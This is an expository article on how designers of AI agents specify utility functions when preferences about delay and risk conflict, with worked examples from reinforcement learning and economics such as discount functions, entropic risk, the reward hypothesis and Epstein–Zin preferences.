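# Specifying utility functions for AI agents when preferences about delay and risk conflict

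## How preferences about delay and risk come into conflict

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Designers of AI agents use these functions to specify what an agent should pursue. If the agent acts over many steps and can't be sure what its actions will bring about, the designer must also decide how much less an outcome counts because it comes later (time preference) and how much expected gain the agent should give up for certainty (risk aversion). In the most common formulas, adjusting one of these preferences tends to change the other.

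### Rewards, returns and policies

Much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A reward is Markovian if it also depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

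Most versions discount that sum. If r_t is the reward that arrives t steps from now, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, 9 at the next step and about 5.9 after five steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that runs up to foundation models, describes γ as "the value of time", but γ often has other work to do as well. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that it also models the chance that a run ends at an unknown moment, and that it keeps learning algorithms stable. A low γ in a working system may therefore reflect an engineering convenience and nobody's impatience.

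An agent that maximises the expected return is neutral towards risk in the reward. It values a certain 50 the same as a coin flip between 100 and nothing. A designer who wants caution has to build it into either the reward numbers or a function of the whole return.

### Expected utility and what a gamble is worth

Expected utility is the usual tool for describing caution. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson defines the expected utility of a gamble as the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, four of which matter most, chooses as if it maximised this sum.

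Completeness requires the agent to have a view on any two gambles: it prefers one of them, or it is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent which likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Under continuity, if B lies strictly between a worse option A and a better option C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence says that if the agent ranks one gamble above another, the ranking survives when both gambles gain the same chance of the same third outcome. (Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom, which he says people often forget: only the final probabilities matter, however many coin tosses produce them.)

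All of these axioms can be disputed. For example, many people say that they would not accept any probability of death, however small, in return for £10. That preference would violate continuity, though Stefánsson observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. More important here, the axioms leave the shape of the utility function open, so a reckless agent and a timid one can both satisfy them. The axioms also place no constraints on preferences about time.

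The shape is what determines risk aversion. If utility flattens as the amount grows, the agent values a gamble below its expected amount, and the sure amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble is the certainty equivalent. One convenient shape is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with utility 1 − exp(−αw) over wealth w. The parameter α sets how averse the agent is. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X under this utility is

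CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)],

where E denotes the probability-weighted average. Researchers who apply the same formula to an agent's return call it the entropic risk measure.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models towards this utility in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They give the example of an even chance of $100 or nothing, with α = 0.01 per dollar. The average of exp(−1) and 1 is 0.684, so the gamble is worth −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38, to the agent. It would take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39, although the expected amount is $50. Its existing wealth makes no difference, because wealth multiplies every term in the average by the same factor, which cancels in any comparison.

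Under CARA, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between a prize and nothing cannot exceed (ln 2)/α, however large the prize. That limit is $69.31 here, so raising the prize from $100 to $1,000 raises the certainty equivalent only to about $69.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the weight of a reward at delay t. The return uses D(t) = γ^t, and two other discount functions are common in the literature.

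| Discount function | Weight at delay t | Factor for one more step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γᵗ | always γ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | rises towards 1 as t grows |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, βγᵗ later, with β below 1 | βγ for the first step, then γ |

The hyperbolic form comes from psychology. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes a reversal that experimenters have observed in people and pigeons. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. If k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $92 today, so the person takes the $100 now. When the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Exponential discounting cannot produce this pattern, because the comparison is always between 100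 and 110γ, whatever the date.

It is less clear how closely people follow a hyperbola. In a study by Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now, which implies annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. But Frederick and colleagues found no sign that rates kept falling once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. That looks closer to the quasi-hyperbolic shape, which has one sharp drop near the present and a constant rate after it. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the next. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) traces how behavioural economists later applied it to a single person, using β to measure present bias.

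### Where the conflicts arise

Preferences about delay and risk can conflict within a single objective. Suppose an agent maximizes a discounted sum of utilities, with the same concave utility function in every period. Frederick and colleagues point out that the function's curvature gives a person a reason to spread consumption over time, while a discount factor below 1 gives a reason to concentrate it in the present. The same curvature that makes the agent cautious about gambles also makes it dislike uneven consumption over time.

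A single utility curve ties an agent's attitude to risk to its attitude to uneven consumption over time. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption and γ = 1. An even gamble on 100 or nothing then has a certainty equivalent of 25, and a certain stream of 100 in one period and nothing in the next is as good as 25 in both. Both answers are 25 because the agent adds the same utilities with equal weights, whether the weights stand for probabilities or periods. Now suppose γ = 0.8 and the agent divides 100 between two periods. With linear utility, it consumes everything in the first period. With square-root utility, it consumes about 61 in the first and 39 in the second, and with logarithmic utility, which is more sharply curved, about 56 and 44. The more risk-averse agent behaves as if it were more patient, even though γ is the same. A designer who wants an agent to avoid gambles but tolerate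 years of low consumption followed by years of high consumption cannot express that preference with one curve.

A different conflict arises when an agent serves several objectives or several principals (the people or groups it acts for) that discount at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, mentions a household robot that has to combine the preferences of Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. His main example is an agent with two objectives of its own. Play brings a reward of 0.5 under a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 under a discount factor of 0.9. Today the agent prefers play, 0.5 to 0.3. Judged from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work tomorrow is worth 0.27, so the agent plans to work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the values are 0.5 and 0.3 again,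 so the agent plays and puts off work once more. This happens because the sum of the two objectives does not discount exponentially, even though each objective does and is consistent over time on its own.

Pitis's agent also faces a conflict between its present plan and its later preferences, which can arise even with a single objective. An agent's preferences are time-consistent when the plan it judges best today is still the one it judges best when the later steps arrive. A sensible agent changes course when it learns something, so Ericson and Laibson compare what a person wants at different times for each possible state of the world. Someone who planned to exercise but twisted an ankle is still consistent if they had always wanted to skip exercise in that case. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that an agent that always measures delay from the current moment has inconsistent preferences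 under any discount function except the exponential one. The quasi-hyperbolic agent is the clearest example, because it applies the penalty β to everything after the present moment, and that moment shifts as time passes.

### Six targets and six best plans

Moghimi and colleagues built a small example in which the discount function and the degree of risk aversion both affect what the agent does. The agent starts in one corner of an 8×8 grid and can move only up or right. Six cells on the diagonal end the run, each with its own payoff. The agent cannot speed up or slow down on the way to a given cell, so it only decides which cell to aim for.

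| Target | Payoff (even odds) | Delay in steps | Weight, exponential (γ = 0.8) | Weight, hyperbolic (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 40 or 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 1/2 |
| T₂ | 70 or 0 | 3 | 0.512 | 1/4 |
| T₃ | 40 or 10 | 5 | 0.328 | 1/6 |
| T₄ | 20 for certain | 7 | 0.210 | 1/8 |
| T₅ | 70 or 20 | 9 | 0.134 | 1/10 |
| T₆ | 40 or 30 | 11 | 0.086 | 1/12 |

They combined each of the two discount functions with three attitudes to risk: neutrality, and the entropic risk measure with α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. They multiplied the payoff by the discount weight, then applied the risk formula to the result. Each of the six combinations has a different best target.

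| Attitude to risk | Best target and its value, exponential | Best target and its value, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | T₂ (17.92) | T₁ (10.00) |
| α = 0.5 | T₃ (4.65) | T₅ (3.23) |
| α = 1.5 | T₄ (4.19) | T₆ (2.79) |

The risk-neutral agent with exponential discounting values T₂ at 17.92, which is the average payoff of 35 multiplied by the discount weight 0.8³ = 0.512. The agent with α = 0.5 and hyperbolic discounting values T₅ at 3.23. T₅ pays 7 or 2 after discounting, the average of exp(−0.5 × 7) and exp(−0.5 × 2) is 0.199, and −2 × ln 0.199 is 3.23.

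Oddly, switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to an earlier target but both risk-averse agents to later ones. Moghimi and colleagues explain this by the step-by-step discount factors, which cross, so the hyperbolic agent is more impatient than the exponential agent at first and more patient later. The risk-neutral agent is in effect choosing between T₁, worth 20 on average, and T₂, worth 35. Waiting the extra two steps for T₂ is better if the wait preserves more than 20/35, or about 57 percent, of the discount weight. Exponential discounting preserves 64 percent and hyperbolic discounting only 50 percent.

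The risk-averse agents never make that comparison. T₁ and T₂ both risk yielding nothing, so the cap of (ln 2)/α applies, and neither can be worth more than 1.39 at α = 0.5 or 0.46 at α = 1.5. These agents therefore choose among the targets from T₃ onwards, where hyperbolic discounting becomes more patient than exponential discounting. With exponential weights, T₃ yields 13.1 or 3.3 and T₅ yields 9.4 or 2.7, so T₃ is better whichever way the coin falls. With hyperbolic weights, T₃ yields 6.7 or 1.7 and T₅ yields 7 or 2, so T₅ is better both ways. The ranking of T₄ and T₆ reverses similarly. Risk aversion determines which delays the agent compares, and the discount function determines which of them it prefers, so a designer who changes only α also changes which part of the discount curve matters.

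Moghimi and colleagues chose the payoffs so that impatience and caution would not both favour near targets. These payoffs are not typical, and a well-chosen example can produce six different answers out of six. The example does show that neither setting can substitute for the other.

In the same grid, an agent's later preferences can also conflict with its plan, even without hyperbolic discounting. The agent with γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5 sets out for T₃. After five moves, T₃ is one move away and T₄ is three moves away. If the agent now reapplies its formula, counting delay from the present, T₃ is an undiscounted gamble on 40 or 10, worth 11.4, and T₄ is a certain 20 two steps further off, worth 12.8, so the agent switches to T₄. When T₃ was distant, discounting shrank the gamble, and a CARA agent applies only a small risk penalty to a small gamble. Once T₃ is one move away, the gamble is no longer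 discounted, so the penalty is larger. Moghimi and colleagues avoid the switch by having the agent judge every step by the preferences it held at the start, which their algorithm does by tracking past rewards.

Researchers have proposed five ways to write an objective when preferences about delay and risk conflict. The simplest view is that one discounted reward is enough if the designer chooses the rewards and the discount factor γ well. Another view is that risk and patience need separate parameters, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. Some researchers would apply the utility function to the whole return instead of to each period. Others argue that when objectives have different discount rates, the weight of each objective has to depend on the history so far. The fifth proposal is to keep the objectives separate until someone chooses among the results.

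People who share one of these views still disagree about whether an agent should keep to its first plan when it later prefers a different one. They also disagree about whether anyone can measure attitudes to risk and to time separately, which a designer would have to do before copying them from a person. It is also an open question whose attitude to risk an agent should have, and whether training can instil it.

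## The view that one discounted reward is enough

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which claims that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". If Sutton is right, a designer who faces a conflict between delay and risk needs only better reward numbers, and perhaps a better γ, rather than a new kind of objective.

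Many researchers assume this view without defending it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, adopts the hypothesis as a working assumption and notes that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

### The case for a single reward

Pitis notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the usual defence has been practical. A reward function describes a task briefly, and designers can often reuse it in a new environment.

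A fixed γ also makes planning easy. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The equation doesn't depend on the past, so some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that the agent takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, regardless of the date or how it got there. Such an agent needs no memory and never has a reason to abandon its plan.

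Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue from axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They begin with preferences over gambles on histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility u. The designer can then define the reward for each step as the change in u that the step produced, but computing this reward may require perfect memory of everything that has happened.

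A Markovian reward needs one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might go afterwards. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A), where u(t) is the reward for the step. Applying this rule to each later step in turn makes the history's utility a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that only preferences satisfying all five axioms have this form.

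The extra axiom is quite demanding. Suppose that γ(t) = 1, two histories are equally likely, and a tedious step must come before one of them. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent about which history it delays, even if one is far better than the other.

The hypothesis therefore holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, so a critic has to find a reasonable goal that violates one. Even goals that satisfy them all may not have a single γ, because γ(t) can differ from step to step.

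### A discount that varies by state and action

Pitis had reached a similar formula in a different way. In his framework, the agent ranks prospects, each pairing a starting state with a policy to follow from there. He assumes that these rankings don't depend on the date or on earlier events, and he adopts the usual expected utility axioms. He then adds three axioms about planning. The first is that the agent is indifferent between policies that would produce identical behaviour. The second is time consistency, which means that the agent ranks two continuation plans the same way before taking an action and just after. The third is that the effect of events on a plan's value shrinks towards zero as they get further into the future.

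The central proof is short. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans that the agent could follow afterwards. It has one utility scale for these plans before it acts and another once it has acted. Time consistency makes the two scales rank every plan, and every gamble over plans, in the same order. Expected utility scales that agree on all gambles can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Hence

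V(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)·E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. R(s, a) is the shift in the zero point and γ(s, a) is the change of unit. This is the generalised Bellman form. Nothing in the axioms makes the change of unit the same for every state and action, so a designer who fixes γ is adding an assumption that rationality, as Pitis defines it, doesn't require.

Pitis's discount factor γ(s, a) can exceed 1 for some state-action pairs, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Bowling and colleagues limit their discount factor to at most 1.

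### The cliff example

Pitis imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can drop from the high path to the middle one, or from the middle one to the low one, but it can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility to each of seven possible routes.

| Route | Utility assigned by Pitis | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
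| Middle path, drop to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then drop | 70 | 70 |
| High path, drop to middle and then low at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The values in the last column come from working backwards. Dropping from the middle path at once is worth 80 and waiting one step first is worth 70, so the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Similarly, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. An agent that stays on a path forever receives its reward at every step, so the total is the reward divided by 1 − 0.9, which gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path. The high path is therefore valued at 10 less than the middle path, when it should be valued at 50 more.

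A different fixed γ doesn't help. The reward for a step on the middle path exceeds the reward on the high path by 10(1 − γ), so over an endless walk the middle path always ends up 10 ahead. The assigned utilities imply two different discounts. On the high path, going down at once beats staying forever by 20, and waiting one step halves that advantage to 10. On the middle path, waiting one step reduces the advantage from 80 to 70, which preserves seven eighths of it. Every utility in the table is correct if staying on the high path has γ = 0.5 and a reward of 25, staying on the middle path has γ = 0.875 and a reward of 0, and the other moves have γ = 0.9.

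Pitis himself proves a result that partly defends the fixed discount. For any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action its correct value, assuming the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The best policy therefore remains the best under that function. When γ = 0.9, the rewards of −2 and −3 belong to that function, and they do lead the agent down to the low path.

Errors appear when the agent falls short of the best policy. Suppose an agent on the high path hasn't discovered the drop from middle to low. With γ fixed at 0.9, staying high looks worth −30, while dropping to the middle and staying there looks worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the agent drops. Under the variable discount, that move is worth −2, and the agent has given up 50.

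Pitis stipulated these utilities, so the example shows that such preferences are coherent but doesn't show whether anyone has them. Their coherence is enough to refute the claim that rationality requires a fixed γ. Work on discounts that vary by state has continued, most recently with *AdaGamma* (2026).

### Several objectives, or a dislike of risk

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) keep γ fixed and consider particular kinds of task. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. If only the best policy mattered, the problem would be trivial, because for any deterministic, stationary policy there is a reward that makes it optimal. But learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the other policies matters in practice.

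Take an agent with several rewards R₁ to Rₖ and some rule for trading off their expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does so. The reason is that a policy's expected return is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Policies with the same expected return on every objective must tie under the rule, so they must also tie under the single reward. The only linear scores with that property are weighted sums of the separate returns. (The proof assumes one γ for all the rewards; objectives with different discount rates run into a separate impossibility.)

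A robot that serves two households provides a counterexample. At each step it earns a reward of 1 for one of them, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it always serves the first household, the expected returns are 10 and 0. If it always serves the second, they are 0 and 10, and if it tosses a fair coin at every step, they are 5 and 5. A designer who wants to maximize the worse-off household's expected return prefers the coin. But a weighted sum of the returns gives the coin 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is midway between 10w₁ and 10w₂, so the coin can't score higher than both alternatives. The designer's goal reduces to a single reward only in degenerate cases, such as when the same household is worse off under every policy.

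A single discounted reward also cannot express strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. Changing the policy can usually bring a fixed gain in speed for an arbitrarily small loss of safety, so no finite weight on safety is large enough to rank all policies correctly.

To make an agent risk-averse, a designer might try to replace a reward R₁ with a reward R₂ whose return is a concave function of R₁'s return. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible if γ is at least 0.5 and the requirement covers every conceivable run, because the returns of two rewards that rank all runs in the same order can then differ only in zero point and unit. This rules out the standard risk-averse utilities, including the logarithmic and CARA forms.

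Let γ = 0.9, and let the agent earn 0 or 1 at each of two steps and nothing later. The designer wants the agent to maximise the expected square root of its return. A success at the second step raises the square root from 0 to 0.95 if the first step failed, and from 1 to 1.38 if the first step succeeded. The reward for that success should therefore be 0.95 in one case and 0.38 in the other, but a Markovian reward can't depend on what happened at the first step.

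Skalse and Abate are unsure whether their proof needs γ to be as high as 0.5, but it does need some minimum. With γ = 0.1, the first difference in reward between two runs outweighs everything after it. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 therefore rank all runs exactly as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 do, even though the two sets of returns are not rescaled versions of each other. The minimum hardly matters in practice because γ is typically 0.9 or more.

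The condition about every conceivable run matters more. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the history. A designer could then give all the reward at the end of each path and make it any function of the original return. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in other environments.

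### The reply that the state was too small

The defenders' reply, which the tree suggests, is that if a reward can't express a goal, the designer may have left something out of the state, and adding it (state augmentation) will let a reward express the goal.

Adding history to the state sometimes lets a single reward express a task it otherwise couldn't. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, showed that Markovian rewards can't express some tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for determining which. In one example with two states and two actions, the agent should take a different action in each state, either left then right or right then left. If a reward makes both of these optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so going left in both is optimal too. If the state also records the agent's last action, the reward can be given for choosing a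 different one. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their extra axiom, which rules out this dependence on earlier actions.

Bowling and colleagues give the same diagnosis for a goal that penalises variance. Suppose the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the reward it didn't receive first, its total is always 1. Any penalty above 2 per unit of variance makes the second policy better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues would add that reward to the state.

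The repair is less complete than they suggest. It lets a reward pick out the best policy in this example, but it doesn't make the penalised score behave like an expected utility. With a penalty of 3, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is below a certain 0, although the gamble can never pay less than 0. This violates independence, and no amount of memory will fix that. The household example has the same problem, as long as the designer cares about expected returns. (If the designer wants the households to fare equally well within each run, memory does help, because the robot can keep a tally.)

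Limits on expected harm also break independence. A taxi might have to maximise fares while keeping its average safety margin at 0 or above. Route A earns 1 with a margin of 0. Route B earns 3 with a margin of −1, which is below the limit, so the taxi prefers A. Route C earns nothing and has a margin of 1. An equal mixture of A and C earns 0.5 on average. An equal mixture of B and C earns 1.5 on average and has an average margin of 0, which meets the limit, so the taxi prefers the mixture with B even though it prefers A to B.

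Defenders can respond that such goals are irrational and that the axioms should exclude them. This seems fair for the variance penalty, which makes an agent refuse a chance of gain even when it has nothing to lose. The response is harder to accept for the taxi, because regulators and firms often set limits on averages and don't seem confused in doing so.

Even where adding memory works, the single reward loses some of its appeal. For a risk-averse agent, the state must include the reward collected so far. For the cliff walker with a fixed γ, it must include the product of the discounts so far, so that after two steps on the high path everything later counts for a quarter. The agent can still have a stationary policy, but over a larger set of states and only because the designer worked out what to record. If the state is the entire history, every goal that satisfies the expected utility axioms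 has a reward. But the designer has to know the utility of whole histories before writing that reward down, and so must already have decided how delay and risk should trade off.

### Risk attitudes that come from budgets and deadlines

The rules for ending a run can change how an agent treats risk, even when the reward is exactly what the designer intended. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that maximises the plain expected sum of its rewards up to a deadline. Its rewards also add to or subtract from a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the run stops, and the agent doesn't bear any loss beyond what was left in the budget.

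One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward in the last round with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

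The moderate answer is best by the designer's numbers. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the agent can lose no more than 10 whether the outcome is −20 or −100, so it chooses the very detailed answer. It makes the same choice in the last round at any budget below 50.

With many rounds left, a small budget has the opposite effect. If 200 rounds remain and each is worth about 7, ending the run early loses about 1,400. A 5 percent chance of that lowers the expected total by about 70, far more than the very detailed answer can gain in a round. The agent then prefers to ask for detail and build up patience slowly. In the calculations by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget needed to do so shrinks as the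 deadline approaches.

The agent's value at budget b shows where these attitudes come from:

V(b) = E[reward, with losses capped at b] + P(survival)·E[V(next budget), given survival].

The cap on losses encourages recklessness, while the chance of survival encourages caution. The equation also has the generalised Bellman form, with the probability of surviving an action in place of γ(s, a). A termination rule can therefore act as a discount that varies by state and action, even if the designer never specified such a discount.

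Their gambling example shows this recklessness. The agent can take a certain 1, or toss a coin to win or lose 10. The certain payment is safer and better on average. Yet in the last round with a budget of 5, the agent counts a loss as only 5, so it values the coin toss at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and gambles. It does so at any budget below 8.

All this is compatible with the reward hypothesis, since the budget is part of the state and the agent maximises an ordinary expected sum. But it is a reason not to infer an agent's attitude to risk from its reward function alone. The model has only one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, and real agents may respond less sharply to deadlines. Still, limits on spending, time or a user's patience are common enough that designers should expect some version of the effect.

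An agent with a budget of 10 loses only 10 when the very detailed answer leaves the user with a loss of 100, so raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't help. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designer has to reward the outcomes of a safer action instead. Here, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral outcome would make the agent ask for detail in the last round. They can guarantee that such a bonus exists only when the safer action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. The guarantee doesn't cover the moderate answer, because both it and the very detailed answer can leave the user satisfied.

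## The view that risk and patience need separate parameters

Some economic models of saving and investment tie risk aversion to consumption smoothing. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* finds no theoretical justification or empirical support for tying them together. Since the late 1970s, economists have developed objectives with one parameter for risk and another for time. In these models, consumption is whatever the agent's decisions provide in a period, and a positive reward can replace it.

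### Why one parameter does two jobs

The usual starting point is discounted expected utility with power utility, u(c) = c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or ln c when ρ = 1. The parameter ρ is the agent's relative risk aversion, which is how averse it is to gambling a given proportion of its consumption.

Now remove the risk. Suppose the agent can set aside a unit today and receive R units in the next period. Under the best plan, it can't gain by moving a little more in either direction, so the marginal utilities must balance:

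c₀^(−ρ) = γR·c₁^(−ρ), and therefore c₁/c₀ = (γR)^(1/ρ).

If R rises by 1 percent, the ratio of later to earlier consumption rises by about 1/ρ percent. This elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how readily the agent moves consumption between periods when the reward for waiting changes. So ψ = 1/ρ, whatever the value of γ.

Raising ρ to make an agent more cautious can also make it extremely reluctant to let its consumption rise over time. Increasing ρ from 2 to 10 lowers the certainty equivalent of an even gamble on 50 or 100 from about 67 to about 54. But with γ close to 1, the same change raises the return the agent needs before it will let its consumption double from one period to the next, from 4 units per unit saved to 1,024. A designer who raised ρ to keep the agent away from gambles presumably didn't want to make it so reluctant to save.

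### The recursive answer

David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced a more general class of preferences in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed the best-known version in 1989. The agent works out its value V in two steps. It first reduces the uncertain value of the next period to a certainty equivalent μ, then combines μ with today's consumption:

μₜ = (Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁^(1−ρ)])^(1/(1−ρ))

Vₜ = [(1−γ)·cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + γ·μₜ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

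*How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) explains that V is measured in units of consumption. It is the constant level of consumption that the agent would find just as good as its actual prospects.

Risk aversion ρ appears only in the first equation. When the future is certain, there is nothing to average, so μ is the next value and ρ has no effect. The elasticity ψ appears only in the second equation, where it sets how willing the agent is to accept uneven consumption over time. The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts relative to the present. If ρ = 1/ψ, the exponents cancel and the formula reduces to discounted expected utility.

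With ρ = 10 and ψ = 2, the agent still values a one-off gamble between permanent consumption levels of 50 and 100 at about 54. But it now lets its consumption double if each unit saved returns 1.41 units, whereas before it required 1,024.

These preferences are also time-consistent. Suppose plans A and B differ only in one state that might occur tomorrow, and the agent would prefer A in that state. Since μ increases with tomorrow's value in that state, and today's value increases with μ, the agent prefers A today as well. It can therefore work backwards, finding the best action in each state of the last period, using those values to find the best action one period earlier, and continuing to the present. Past consumption never enters the calculation, so the agent doesn't need to remember it.

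Infinite horizons are harder because there is no last period to start from. The usual method repeats the calculation until the values settle. The usual proof that they settle relies on each round shrinking any error by at least the factor γ. Under the Epstein–Zin formula, a small error in μ is multiplied by γ(V/μ)^(1/ψ) when it passes into V, and this multiplier can exceed 1 when the future is worth much less than the present. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) gives other proofs for Markov decision processes. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) derives conditions that, in the Epstein–Zin case, limit how fast consumption can grow after an allowance for risk. The difficulty can matter in practice, as when Epstein and colleagues' algorithm failed to find a solution for a more persistent form of volatility from the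 finance literature.

### A taste for early news

The main drawback of separating the parameters is that the agent cares when it learns things, even if it can't use the information. Epstein and colleagues give the example of someone whose consumption is fixed for two periods and then stays high or low forever, depending on a coin toss. Under discounted expected utility, it doesn't matter whether the toss happens one period before the change or at the moment of the change. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, the agent prefers the early toss if ρ > 1/ψ and the late toss if ρ < 1/ψ.

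The arithmetic is easy in the limiting case where ψ is infinite, so that the agent doesn't mind uneven consumption, and there is no discounting. (To remove discounting, we drop the factor 1−γ, which only sets the scale, and then set γ to 1.) The value of a plan at any date is then current consumption plus the certainty equivalent of what follows. Let ρ = 2, so that the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the harmonic mean of its two outcomes. Suppose the agent will receive a sure 1 next period and then either 1 or 3 with even odds.

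If the agent learns the result next period, its total will be either 2 or 4, which it values at the harmonic mean, 2/(1/2 + 1/4), or about 2.67. If it learns the result only in the final period, it first values the gamble on 1 or 3 at 2/(1 + 1/3) = 1.5, then adds the sure 1 to get 2.5. The agent prefers early news because it dislikes proportional risk, which is smaller when the sure 1 is included in both outcomes of the gamble. It would give up one sixteenth of its consumption, about 6 percent, to have the coin tossed one period sooner.

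Epstein and colleagues call this fraction the timing premium. They calculated it for an agent that could have all its lifetime risk resolved next month. These are their results when consumption growth each month is independent of earlier growth:

| Relative risk aversion | ψ = 1.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 0.2 | ψ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 10 | 9.5% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ρ = 5 | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% | −0.8% |
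| ρ = 2 | 1.2% | 0.9% | −0.9% | −1.1% |
| ρ = 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.0% | −1.2% |

The premium is zero where ρ = 1/ψ. Where it is negative, the agent would pay to be kept in the dark.

Premiums are much larger when good and bad spells persist. In the long-run risk model that financial economists use to explain share prices, with ψ = 1.5, the agent would give up 23 or 24 percent of its consumption at ρ = 7.5 and 29 to 31 percent at ρ = 10. In a model of rare economic disasters whose probability changes slowly, the figure is 42 percent.

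### Whether an artificial agent should pay

Epstein and colleagues find such premiums implausible. Consumption in their thought experiment is already fixed, so the agent can't save more or change its investments after hearing the news. They ask why anyone should give up 25 percent "just to know earlier, when I can't even use that information?" They admit that they are relying on introspection and that others may feel differently.

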